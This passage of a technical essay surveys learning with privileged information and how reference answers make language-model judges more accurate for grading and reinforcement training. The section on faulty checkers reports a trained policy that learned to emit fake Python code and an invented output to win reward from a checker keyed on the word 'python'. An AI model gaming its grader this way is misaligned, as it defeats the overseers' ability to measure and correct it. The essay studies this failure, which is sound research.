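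Much of the original result still holds. Sharoni and Sabato prove that the combined dimension is at most about 13.77(d + d\* + 1), so it still grows at most in proportion to d + d\*. The 1/n rate remains, but it has a larger constant and starts at a larger n. Their proof covers only losses of 0 or 1 with C = 1, a narrower range than in the original theorem. The four-point example is unchanged because only four points ever occur in it. No set of functions can label more than four points in every way there, so V = 4 is a safe value.

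Their second result is more damaging to the hope that any rich source of extra information will help. They compare the best available guarantees for learning with and without x\*. Let e be the training error rate of ordinary ERM, and define

r(d) = (8d ln(n + 1) + 4 ln(4/δ)) / n

The guarantee for ordinary ERM is then

e + √(e × r(d)) + r(d)

For Privileged ERM, let g be the share of training examples that the correcting function flags, u the share that it leaves unflagged and the rule gets wrong, and d′ the dimension of the class that describes these unflagged mistakes. The guarantee is

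g + u + √(g × r(d\*)) + √(u × r(d′)) + r(d\*) + r(d′)

Sharoni and Sabato prove that g + u is never smaller than e. Flagging an example doesn't remove its error, so any improvement has to come from the remaining terms. These include the learner's uncertainty about how many new examples it would flag, which grows with d\*.

Suppose there are 100,000 training examples, d = 10, δ = 0.05 and ordinary ERM has a training error rate of 20%. The ordinary guarantee is then 25.3%. In the most favourable case, the correcting function flags exactly the 20% that ERM gets wrong. If d′ is d + d\*, the privileged guarantee is then 23.3% for d\* = 2 but 27.1% for d\* = 10. In general, Sharoni and Sabato can show an improvement only if d\* is no larger than d and ordinary ERM makes some errors on the training data. They also prove that the privileged guarantee can't be better if d\* is much above 2.25d.

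The dimension d\* is a property of the functions the learner considers, not of x\* itself. A long report can still give a small d\* if the learner uses it only to check something simple, such as whether the pathologist doubted the label. Keeping d\* small is harder when x\* is a high-resolution image and the rule has to work from a low-resolution one, the kind of application Sharoni and Sabato have in mind.

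These limits apply to worst-case guarantees, and to learners that find the rule with the fewest errors. Practical methods usually minimise a substitute that is easier to compute, such as the SVM's total slack. On the five biopsies, the SVM chose a threshold of 6.5, which misclassifies two training images, although other thresholds misclassify only one. SVM+ used the pathologist's doubt to choose one of those other thresholds. Sharoni and Sabato suggest that privileged information may help by bringing the substitute closer to the true number of errors, even when d\* is large.

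### Comparing learners at a fixed sample size

A tighter guarantee does not prove a lower error rate. To prove that privileged information helps with, say, 500 examples, one would have to show that the ordinary learner's error is at least some amount and that the privileged learner's error is below that amount. Jung and Johansson (2022), in *Efficient learning of nonlinear prediction models with time-series privileged information*, write that they know of no general theory tight enough to do this.

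In the four-point example, with ε = 0.01 and 500 examples, Pechyony and Vapnik's lower bound gives the ordinary learner at least a 37% chance of an error rate one percentage point or more above the best rule's. If the unspecified constant K is 1, their upper bound puts the privileged learner's error rate at most 16 points above the best rule's, with 95% confidence. Both bounds could hold even if the privileged learner did worse than the ordinary one.

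Jung and Johansson prove a result comparing learning with and without privileged information in one special case, extending earlier work on linear systems. The learner predicts the end of a time series from its beginning, and the privileged information is what happens in between. In one of their experiments, the learner predicts how a patient with or at risk of Alzheimer's disease will score on a test of mental function four years after a first examination. Measurements after one, two and three years are available only for past patients. An ordinary learner fits the final score directly to the first examination. The privileged learner fits one step at a time, from the first examination to year one, from year one to year two and so on, and then chains the steps together.

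The theorem assumes that the patient's underlying state changes linearly from step to step, with Gaussian noise, and that the learner can recover this state up to a linear transformation. Then, for any number of examples,

expected error with privileged information = expected error without it − a variance

The variance measures how much the ordinary learner's predictions still change from one training set to another when the privileged learner's predictions are held fixed. It can't be negative, so the privileged learner is never worse on average. The advantage disappears when the learner has at least as many features as training examples, because the two methods then give the same predictions.

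If the learner represents the state badly, errors can build up along the chain. On one artificial dataset, the linear version of the method did worse than ordinary least squares for this reason. The versions that allow nonlinear features used examples more efficiently than their ordinary counterparts on almost all tasks and sample sizes.

Intermediate measurements are useful because they lie on the path from x to the outcome. *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information* (Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues, 2024) analyses a contrasting case, in which x and x\* are independent and both affect the outcome linearly. In that case, distillation from a teacher that uses both makes the student's estimates slightly noisier. With 200 examples, 50 ordinary features, 20 privileged ones, and equal contributions from the privileged features and from random noise, the paper's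 formulas give an expected squared error in the student's weights about 8% higher than without a teacher. The teacher has to estimate 20 extra weights, and what it learns about x\* doesn't help the student because x\* can't be predicted from x.

### Potential and realization

Each proof so far concerns a particular learning method. Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, look for an account that does not depend on the method. They separate the *potential* of privileged information, which is how much a learner could gain if it always had x\*, from its *realization*, which is how much of that gain remains when the learner has to work without x\*.

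Their tool, PAC-Bayes theory, gives guarantees for learners that spread their bets over many rules. The learner starts with a *prior*, a set of weights on the rules that it fixes before seeing the data, and then shifts weight towards rules that fit. The guarantee gets worse as the average training error rises and as the weights move further from the prior. The best compromise multiplies each rule's prior weight by e^(−λ × training error), where λ sets how much the data count. The strength of the guarantee then depends on the data through a single number, the *partition function*:

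Z = prior average of e^(−λ × training error)

Z is large if rules drawn at random from the prior often fit the training data well. Bokov and colleagues calculate Z for rules that read only x, and Z\* for rules that read both x and x\*. If log Z\* − log Z is positive, the learner that keeps x\* has the tighter guarantee. The test uses only training data and doesn't require training either learner first.

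In an example with four rules, equal prior weights and λ = 10, the rules' training errors are 50%, 50%, 30% and 10% when they use x\*. Without x\*, the last rule's error rises to 30% and the others stay the same. This gives log Z\* = −2.23 with x\* and log Z = −3.57 without it. The difference is 1.34, so the privileged information could reduce the number of examples needed.

For realization, Bokov and colleagues introduce a *deployment map*, which converts each rule that uses x\* into one that doesn't. For example, it could average the rule's predictions over the values of x\* that are likely given x. They state that the deployed learner has a tighter guarantee than an ordinary one if log Z\* − log Z exceeds λ times the average rise in training error caused by removing x\*. In the four-rule example, the average rise is about 17 percentage points, because most of the weight is on the rule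 that loses accuracy without x\*. The gap would therefore have to exceed 1.71, but it is only 1.34.

Bokov and colleagues prove that the best compromise without x\* has the tightest guarantee of any way of weighting the ordinary rules. The deployed learner is one such weighting, with the same prior, so its guarantee can't be tighter. Their method can measure the potential benefit of x\*, but the gap never certifies that the deployed learner achieves it. The deployed learner may still have a lower true error rate than the compromise, because a guarantee is only an upper limit on error.

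Their experiments suggest that the measure of potential is still informative. In the first, a learner estimated the shape of two overlapping clusters from eight points, and the privileged information was which cluster each point came from. Across different degrees of overlap, with 14 random datasets for each, the correlation between the log gap and the improvement on new data was 0.911. In the second, a classifier learned a circular boundary from 50 points, with errors in the labels near the boundary. The privileged information was a reading of each point's distance from the boundary. As the researchers added noise to this reading, the log gap and the gain in accuracy shrank to zero together. The guarantees do not strictly apply to either experiment, because both used losses with no upper limit. The deployment map lost nothing in either experiment.

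### Doubts from experiments

Vapnik's early results with SVM+ encouraged many researchers to try privileged information, and several reported gains. For example, Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) found in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information* that giving image classifiers attributes, bounding boxes and image tags during training could improve accuracy. Provodin and colleagues reran well-known experiments and argue that researchers have often credited privileged information with gains that came from something else.

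Some of the gains disappeared with more data. In the rerun of the simulation by Lopez-Paz and colleagues where x\* was the exact distance from the true boundary, distillation again reached 95% accuracy with 200 training examples, against 87% without it. The ordinary model improved to 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000. Needing 200 examples instead of 2,000 is roughly what the theory predicts. But the exact distance is almost the same as the oracle's slacks, and few real teachers could supply it.

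Other gains disappeared with longer training. Lopez-Paz and colleagues also taught a student to recognise handwritten digits from 7 by 7 pixel images, with a teacher that saw them at 28 by 28. They stopped training after 50 passes through the data. When Provodin and colleagues trained every model for longer, the student's advantage soon vanished. The original comparison also didn't count the 50 passes needed to train the teacher.

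A third experiment tested TRAM, a neural network with two outputs that share their early layers. One output receives x\* and trains the shared layers, and the other learns to predict without x\*. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network, but it learned equally fast when Provodin and colleagues replaced x\* with zeros, so the advantage came from the network's design. They found a similar problem in the robot-arm experiment, where the student improved as the teacher's predictions approached zero.

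They then tried both methods on four real datasets. The scores for shoppers and heart disease measure how well the model ranks cases, from 0 for chance to 100 for a perfect ranking. The scores for the other two datasets are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Without x\* | Distillation | TRAM | Teacher, which keeps x\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a shopper buy? | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
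| Does a patient have heart disease? | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| Is an asteroid hazardous? | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Does a patient smoke or drink? | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

The teacher did better on every task, so the privileged information was relevant, or had "potential" in Bokov and colleagues' terms. But there was no "realization", because neither method measurably improved a model that worked without that information.

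The amount of data affects how much this counts against Vapnik's argument, which predicts the largest gains when examples are scarce. The heart disease, asteroid and smoking datasets each have between about 90,000 and 900,000 examples, and Provodin and colleagues did not test SVM+ or Privileged ERM on them. They accept that their results do not rule out real gains, but they found no solid evidence of any in realistic conditions.

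More favourable evidence has since come from *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026). Ding and Akoglu trained a model to find outliers in tables. Such models learn from millions of artificial rows, so developers know exactly which program generated each table, but they normally discard this knowledge. Ding and Akoglu instead gave the model an encoded description of the program during training, while a second component learned to reconstruct the description from the table alone. They gradually replaced the true description with the reconstruction, so that the finished model could work without the true one.

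On 57 real datasets, the privileged model was statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary one after about 30% fewer training passes (650 against 920, and 700 against 1,050). However, failing to detect a difference is weaker evidence than showing that the two are equal. The setting is also unusually favourable, because the true source of the data is known and the table contains many clues to it.

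Ding and Akoglu point out that the theory describes when privileged information can speed up learning but includes no method for designing it, so developers have to find useful kinds by trial and error. In their own trials, the form of the information mattered a lot. The benefit disappeared when they encoded the same programs with two off-the-shelf language models instead of an encoder trained for the purpose.

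## How a reference answer changes the judge's task

A judge has the reference answer every time it grades, so the reference is an ordinary input and only part of Vapnik's theory carries over. The main argument for giving judges a reference is the simpler idea that comparing two answers is easier than finding one.

### Who goes without the reference

Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Graders Should Cheat*, borrowed the term "privileged information" from Vapnik for anything that a grading model receives and the models it grades do not. Vapnik used the term for information that is available during training but not when the trained model is used. Zhou and colleagues' graders evaluate finished models, so their definition doesn't require any training.

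The judge keeps the reference, so it resembles the teacher models in Provodin and colleagues' experiments, which benefited from x\*, rather than the students, which worked without it. It doesn't need slacks, correcting functions or a teacher to point out where the best rule fails.

Vapnik and Izmailov's argument starts from the premise that a learner needs far fewer examples when a small set of rules contains one that makes no mistakes. This premise does carry over to the judge. To make no mistakes without references, a judge must in effect know the answer to every question, whereas a judge with references may need only the rule "accept the response if its final figure matches the reference".

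The policy doesn't see the reference, but the theorems don't cover it either. They assume labelled examples from one fixed distribution, whereas a policy learns from its own responses, which change with every update, and receives scores instead of correct labels. The closest method in the earlier theory is Lopez-Paz and colleagues' distillation, in which a teacher that reads x\* trains a student that doesn't. Their teacher gives a probability for every class, so it can direct the student to an answer the student would never have proposed, while a judge can only score what the policy writes. On a ten-option question, being told the right option gives 3.3 bits of information, but a yes-or-no verdict on one attempt gives at most one bit. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simplified model of this training that even a perfect judge can't improve a policy that never succeeds,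 which is the case OpenAI warns about.

The policy can therefore benefit only through better scores. The argument that a reference helps has four steps: grading without one often requires solving the question, a reference lets the judge compare answers instead, comparing is easier to learn than solving, and better scores let the policy learn from fewer responses. None of these steps holds for every task.

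### When grading means solving

In competition mathematics, the answer is a short expression, and a judge can't tell whether 204 is right by looking at it. Kim argues in the blog post *rethinking verifiability* that checking such a response without the true answer is almost as hard as producing one. Kim adds that a judge does better when it can read the policy's reasoning, because most of the useful evidence is in the derivation.

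In one special case, checking and solving are provably equivalent. In *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025) consider a judge that reads a solution step by step and must object at the first departure from the only accepted proof. Anyone with such a judge could write the proof by trying each possible next step until the judge accepts one. If there are ten possible steps at each of 20 stages, this takes at most 200 attempts, although there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. So if solving is hard, this kind of judging must be hard too, at least when there are few possible steps at each stage.

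The same paper gives a contrasting example, a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables, a list of conditions, and exactly one assignment that satisfies them all. Checking a completed assignment takes one pass through the list, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can find the assignment for every such puzzle. The judge can wait for the whole solution, so it doesn't have to know at each stage which step leads to the answer.

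Sudoku is a familiar puzzle of this type. The AI researcher Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, compares it with tasks that are much harder to check:

| Task | Checking a response without a reference | What a reference would add |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in a Sudoku grid | Quick, with 27 rows, columns and boxes to inspect | Almost nothing for a completed grid |
| Add two 900-digit numbers | About as much work as doing the sum | A digit-by-digit comparison |
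| Solve a competition maths problem | Often close to solving it | A quick comparison |
| Name a Dutch soccer player | Some research | A list, which settles only the names on it |
| Propose a healthy new diet | Years of study | The result of that study, if someone has done it |

A reference is most valuable in the middle of this range. The judge can check a completed Sudoku without one, and nobody has an answer to supply for the new diet. In between, a professional can work out the answer once, before training starts. An unaided judge has to work it out again for every response, which means 16 times per visit to a question if the policy writes 16 responses each time.

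### What comparing involves

When answers are short, comparing a response with the reference is close to mechanical. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a benchmark of university entrance exam questions, gives a language model judge the correct answer and asks only whether the response is correct. On questions with whole-number answers, the judge agreed with exact matching on 99.31% of the 70,431 responses from which a program could extract a final answer. The judge was more lenient than exact matching in 351 of the 483 disagreements and stricter in the other 132.

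Human graders also benefit from a reference answer. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, two of the researchers graded a model's answers with the official answer and the relevant legal documents in front of them. Their grades had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, and the paper notes that the reference material made reliable grading feasible even without specialised legal expertise. Graders who were guessing about the law would be unlikely to agree so often, though agreement alone doesn't prove that both researchers were right.

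A reference answer is less helpful when a question has several right answers. Suppose the question is Wei's "Name a Dutch soccer player", the reference is Johan Cruyff, and the policy writes Dennis Bergkamp. A judge that only compares names will reject this correct response. To accept it, the judge has to know or find out who Bergkamp is, which is the work the reference was meant to save. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes this trade-off for short factual answers. Judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and judges that rely on references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit.

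Even when a question has only one right answer, the judge has to recognise it in other forms, such as √2/2 for 1/√2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty judges, reports an audit of widely used programs for checking mathematical answers. Four configurations of these programs were given reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, and accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Yan and colleagues found that language model judges also often reject responses that list the right values in a different order from the reference or leave an expression unsimplified.

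Comparing an answer with a reference gets harder as the answer gets longer. Two proofs of the same theorem may share no steps, so when a proof differs from the reference, the judge has to check its reasoning directly and can use the reference to confirm little more than the conclusion. Zhou and colleagues suggest that checklists suit mathematical proofs poorly for this reason, and that full solutions may give a grader more flexibility. Comparison therefore ranges from string matching to a task that may require nearly as much skill as solving the question.

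### How many examples a judge needs

Balcan and colleagues also calculate how many graded examples it takes to learn a judge. In their simplest setting, the learner has a finite set H of candidate judges, one of which is perfect, and picks any candidate that makes no mistakes on the training examples. With probability 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most ε if the number of training examples is

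n = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of candidates. The proof is short. A candidate with an error rate of ε or more gets through n examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even if every candidate were that bad, the chance that at least one of them gets through could not exceed |H| × (1 − ε)ⁿ, and at this n that is no more than δ.

Suppose a judge has to grade responses to a fixed set of 1,000 multiple-choice questions with ten options each, and starts with no idea of the answers. Without references, every possible answer key is a candidate judge, so |H| = 10¹⁰⁰⁰. With ε = δ = 0.05,

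n = (2,302.6 + 3.0) / 0.05 ≈ 46,000

With references, the judge needs only a rule for comparing. The candidates might differ in whether they ignore capital letters, whether they accept an option's text in place of its letter, and which option they count if the response mentions two. If there are 100 such rules,

n = (4.6 + 3.0) / 0.05 ≈ 152

A rule that errs 5% of the time has about a 0.04% chance of making no errors on 152 examples, so the chance that at least one of 100 such rules does this is about 4%. The comparison rule also works on a new question that comes with a reference, but an answer key for the first 1,000 questions doesn't help with the next one.

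The formula gives an upper bound, and the gap between 46,000 and 152 exaggerates the advantage of having references. Even a learner that starts from nothing could need far fewer than 46,000 examples. If each example told it the right option for a question picked at random, it would have seen 95% of the questions after about 3,000 examples. A pretrained language model also starts with a great deal of knowledge, while the formula treats all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ answer keys as possible. If the model already knows 900 of the answers, 10¹⁰⁰ keys remain and the bound falls to about 4,700. Most of the judges that Yan and colleagues tested without references did better than chance, and the best was right about 80% of the time. A pretrained model probably also has a fair idea of how to compare answers before it sees any examples. So we can't use either number to predict how many examples a real judge needs. But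 references still keep the amount to be learned from growing with the number of questions the judge can't answer.

The figure of 152 assumes that one of the 100 comparison rules is perfect, which may not be true if equivalence is hard to establish. If no rule is perfect, the learner has to estimate which one errs least, and Vapnik's slow rate applies again. A standard bound for that problem requires about 6,600 examples to get within five percentage points of the best rule.

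Learning also takes more examples when a problem has several right answers. Balcan and colleagues consider a learner that sees one randomly chosen correct solution per problem and no incorrect ones, which is roughly what a file of reference solutions contains. They require that the judge never accept a faulty solution. Their algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the solutions seen so far, and accepts a new solution only if all the remaining candidates do. The number of examples needed now grows with |H| instead of log |H|, and their lower bound shows that this can't be avoided in general. With 100 candidates, their proof gives about 1,450 examples for a judge that accepts 95% of correct solutions, nearly ten times the earlier 152.

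### From better scores to fewer responses

How much a policy can learn from a judge's verdicts depends on the judge's *discrimination*, J, which statisticians call Youden's index:

J = share of correct responses accepted − share of incorrect responses accepted

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that accepts everything or decides by coin toss has a J of 0, and one that accepts wrong responses at a higher rate than correct ones has a negative J. The language model judge in *Beyond Case Law* accepted 85% of the answers that people marked correct and 3% of those they marked incorrect, so its J was 0.82.

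Take a lenient judge that accepts 90% of correct responses and 70% of wrong ones, so that J = 0.2. It might be grading mostly on how convincing a response looks. A discerning judge also accepts 90% of correct responses but only 10% of wrong ones, so its J is 0.8. If an accepted response scores 1 and a rejected one 0, the average gap in score between correct and wrong responses is exactly J. With n graded responses of each kind, the standard error of the observed gap is

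√((a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / n)

where a and b are the shares of correct and wrong responses that the judge accepts. For the gap to be at least two standard errors,

n = 4 × (a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)) / J²

For the lenient judge, this is 4 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 = 30 responses of each kind. For the discerning judge, it is 4 × (0.09 + 0.09) / 0.64 = 1.1, which rounds up to 2.

Standard errors are a crude guide with so few responses, but the exact probabilities support the same conclusion. With two correct and two wrong responses, the discerning judge gives the correct pair the higher total 95% of the time. The lenient judge does so 43% of the time, gives the two pairs equal totals 47% of the time, and gives the wrong pair the higher total 10% of the time.

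Rad and colleagues apply this to the group-based training method described earlier, in which each response's advantage depends on how its reward compares with the rest of its group. On average, a correct response's advantage exceeds a wrong one's by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If a quarter of the responses are correct, as in the earlier example with 4 out of 16, the difference is 2.31 for a perfect judge, 1.75 for the discerning judge and 0.46 for the lenient one.

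In their model, the sign of J determines the outcome of training and its size determines the speed. Wrong responses eventually die out if J is positive, the policy drifts if J is zero, and it unlearns what it knew if J is negative. Late in training, the lenient judge would take four times as long as the discerning one to reduce the policy's error rate to the same level. This ratio is smaller than the earlier 30 to 2 because it measures the average pull towards correct responses, while the earlier calculation counts the responses needed to distinguish that pull from chance. When Rad and colleagues trained a small model on Python tasks and corrupted the verdicts at random, accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, as the model predicts.

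Other experiments fit this picture only partly. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving a J of 0.2. One model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of maths problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But a different model collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was higher, at 0.4. The type of error also matters. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, a policy scored 20.8 with no errors. With J at 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct code and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong code.

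### Errors that don't average out

The figures of 30 and 2 assume that each verdict is wrong independently of the others, so the errors cancel out over more responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studies judges whose errors depend on what the response contains. A policy can learn to trigger such errors, and more training then makes the problem worse.

They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an exact checker that had the correct answers but was given deliberate faults. One fault made the checker accept any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong response, so almost all responses earned the same reward. This left the policy little to learn from, and its accuracy stalled. Another fault made the checker accept any response that contained the word "python". The policy learned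 to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

J at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Some faults that led to collapse produced very few false acceptances at first. In one comparison, a checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer only stalled the policy, while an asymmetric version with a lower error rate made it collapse. Systematically rejecting correct responses did less damage. When the checker rejected answers in a particular format, the policy learned to avoid that format and eventually caught up.

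Errors can also be shared across verdicts without anyone exploiting them. Gupta and Joshi report a study that found a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although part of this may reflect how hard the question was. At that level of correlation, eight verdicts are worth about as much as 1.7 independent ones. Using more judges doesn't solve the problem. Another study in their survey found that nine leading language model judges together supplied only about two independent votes. And if every judge has the same incomplete reference, averaging their scores can't restore the answers that reference omits.

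J can also differ from one question to the next. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tasks whose tests passed some wrong programs. The tests still separated right programs from wrong ones on average, and training did not make wrong programs more common, as expected when J is positive. But close to half of the wrongly given reward went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks. A reference answer can produce the same unevenness. It removes the errors an unaided judge makes when a wrong response is persuasive, but any gap in the reference will affect every verdict on that question.

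Finally, J can change as the policy improves. Balcan and colleagues point out that their simplest guarantee covers only responses like those the judge learned from, and that a policy moves away from those responses because it reacts to the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without references that rejected 68% of wrong responses from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones. If it accepted 90% of correct responses from both, its J would fall from 0.58 on weak models to 0.07 on strong ones, and the number of graded responses needed of each kind would rise from 4 to about 190. A reference should slow this decline on questions with short answers, because comparing a wrong number with the right one is no harder when the wrong one comes from a strong model.

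### Debate and more capable judges

A reference answer gives the judge information that the policy lacks. In debate, another proposal for helping a weak judge grade a strong model, the judge chooses between the arguments of models that have more information than it does. In a well-known series of experiments, only the debaters could read the passage under discussion, so the judge depended on whatever evidence they quoted.

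In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note that debate helps less when the judge can also read the passage, which suggests that part of its benefit comes from retrieving evidence. They tested a version with no hidden material. A strong model proposed a solution to a coding or logic problem, a second copy of the model agreed or disagreed as a critic, and a weaker judge gave a verdict. In one pairing, the strong model could solve 62.5% of the problems by itself and the judge could solve 12.5%.

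Adding a critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings, compared with letting the judge hear only the proposer's defence. In those three, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, which raises J by roughly 0.07 to 0.10. Almost all the gain came from the critic's opening statement. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairings, the judge tended to accept the critic's view without checking it, and debate had no effect.

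Unlike a debate judge, a judge with a reference answer is usually instructed to take that answer as true and check only the response. This makes its job easier, but only because somebody established the answer beforehand.

A more capable judge improves grading on every question, including those that nobody has answered, but it costs more to run and may fall behind as policies improve. A reference answer helps with only one question, but it lets a weak judge grade a much stronger policy on that question. In Yan and colleagues' tests, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and the reference answers was right about 81% of the time, slightly more often than a 235-billion-parameter judge from the same family without them. The judge still needs enough ability to compare a response with the reference, and the smallest model in that test, with one billion parameters, did no better with the reference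 answers than without them.

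## How much a reference answer improves a judge

In published tests, a correct reference answer makes almost every judge more accurate. The size of the gain depends mainly on whether the judge could have answered the question without help. The gain can disappear if the judge is too weak to compare two answers, or if the reference is only one of many good answers.

### Questions the judge can and cannot answer

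Krumdick and colleagues tested judges on the 160 questions in BFF-Bench and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an older test of chat models. Six language models answered all 200 questions, and the researchers collected three human grades for each of the 1,200 responses. They dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders were unsure or reached no majority.

Five of the six models then acted as judges. They graded the responses with no reference, with a reference the judge had written itself, and with one written by a person. Since the judges had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The figures are Cohen's kappa between the judge and the human graders:

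| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

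The human reference raised the average kappa from 0.42 to 0.59 on questions the judge could answer, and from 0.12 (close to guessing) to 0.65 on questions it couldn't. GPT-4o had the largest rise on these failed questions, from 0.16 to 0.81. It failed relatively few, so both figures have a margin of error of about 0.14, but the rise is far larger than that. With a reworded prompt, its kappa rose from 0.10 to 0.67.

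Surprisingly, GPT-4o with a reference had a higher kappa on the questions it had failed (0.81) than on those it had answered correctly (0.59). The mix of responses probably explains this. If GPT-4o got a question right, most of the other models probably did too, and such a lopsided mix lowers kappa. F1, which doesn't correct for chance, was 0.84 on the failed questions and 0.86 on the others.

A judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a human one. Krumdick and colleagues also ran a pairwise test, where the judge picked the correct response out of two. With its own answers as references, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.86 on questions it could answer and only 0.16 on those it could not. With no reference, its kappa on the questions it could not answer was higher, at 0.30.

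### The reference has to be correct

Human references might help a judge because they are well written or because they are correct. To find out, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and replaced the human references with GPT-4o's answers, which people had already checked. They also tried references from unrelated questions, and human references edited to reach a wrong conclusion in the same style.

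| Reference | Kappa across the five judges |
|---|---|
| Human, correct | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human, edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

The margins of error for the two correct references overlap, so who wrote the reference seems to matter much less than whether it is correct. Judges did worse with a wrong reference than with none. Part of that drop comes from judges following their instructions, since trusting a wrong reference means rejecting correct responses.

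These results suggest that references can be built more cheaply by having a model write the answers and people check them. The checking is necessary because the model's answers can be wrong. GPT-4 wrote the MT-Bench references for the 40 maths and reasoning questions, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of them were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference has a 3 where it should have −3, so it gives an area of zero instead of 3 and states that the three points lie on a line. The researchers rewrote the faulty references before running their own tests.

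### Small judges with references

Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the smallest judges in the study, had an overall kappa of 0.63 with human references, compared with 0.47 for GPT-4o without them. VerifyBench shows the same effect across a wider range of sizes. Yan and colleagues built it from 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response, so a judge that guesses at random scores 50%. At least two people checked every response. The researchers also built a harder set of 1,000 responses on which five strong judges had split three to two.

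| Judge | Ordinary set, no reference | Ordinary set, with reference | Hard set, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.0% | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.4% | 61.0% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.5% | 44.2% | 25.6% |

Removing the reference lowered the accuracy of eleven of the twelve judges in this test by between 5.6 and 19 percentage points. Qwen3-1.7B lost the most. The two smallest Llama models are bad at comparing answers, so the reference helped them little or not at all. Percentage points understate how much a strong judge gains, though. The reference cut Qwen3-32B's error rate by four-fifths, from 21.1% to 4.2%, but only halved Qwen3-1.7B's.

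The hard set shows what remains difficult once the judge has the reference answer. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and CompassVerifier-32B, a model trained to check answers, had the best score, 87.9%. But 709 of the 1,000 responses are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 70.9%, about as much as GPT-4o (72.6%) or Qwen3-235B. A fixed program, math-verify, scored 76.0%, compared with only 67.0% on the ordinary set, probably because it rejects whatever it can't match, which helps when most responses are wrong. The set is also unfair to Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B, which were among the five judges whose disagreements Yan and colleagues used to select it.

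### A current frontier judge

Most of these judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models can solve far more problems. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested a current model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and two small open models. The 755 questions are about perovskite solar cells, such as the median efficiency of cells made in a certain way. A program computed the answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 responses, of which 20.4% were correct.

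The judges worked under three conditions. In the first, they received the computed answer and a rule for how close to it a response had to be. In the second, they received up to eight passages the system had retrieved from the scientific literature, along with any database queries it had run. In the third, they had only the question and the response.

| Judge | What it received | Kappa | Wrong responses accepted | Correct responses rejected |
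|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Reference answer | 0.982 | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.576 | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Nothing extra | 0.557 | 11.1% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Reference answer | 0.673 | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.226 | 30.1% | 40.9% |
| | Nothing extra | 0.087 | 45.7% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reference answer | 0.621 | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| | Retrieved material | 0.248 | 25.6% | 44.5% |
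| | Nothing extra | 0.112 | 58.0% | 22.4% |

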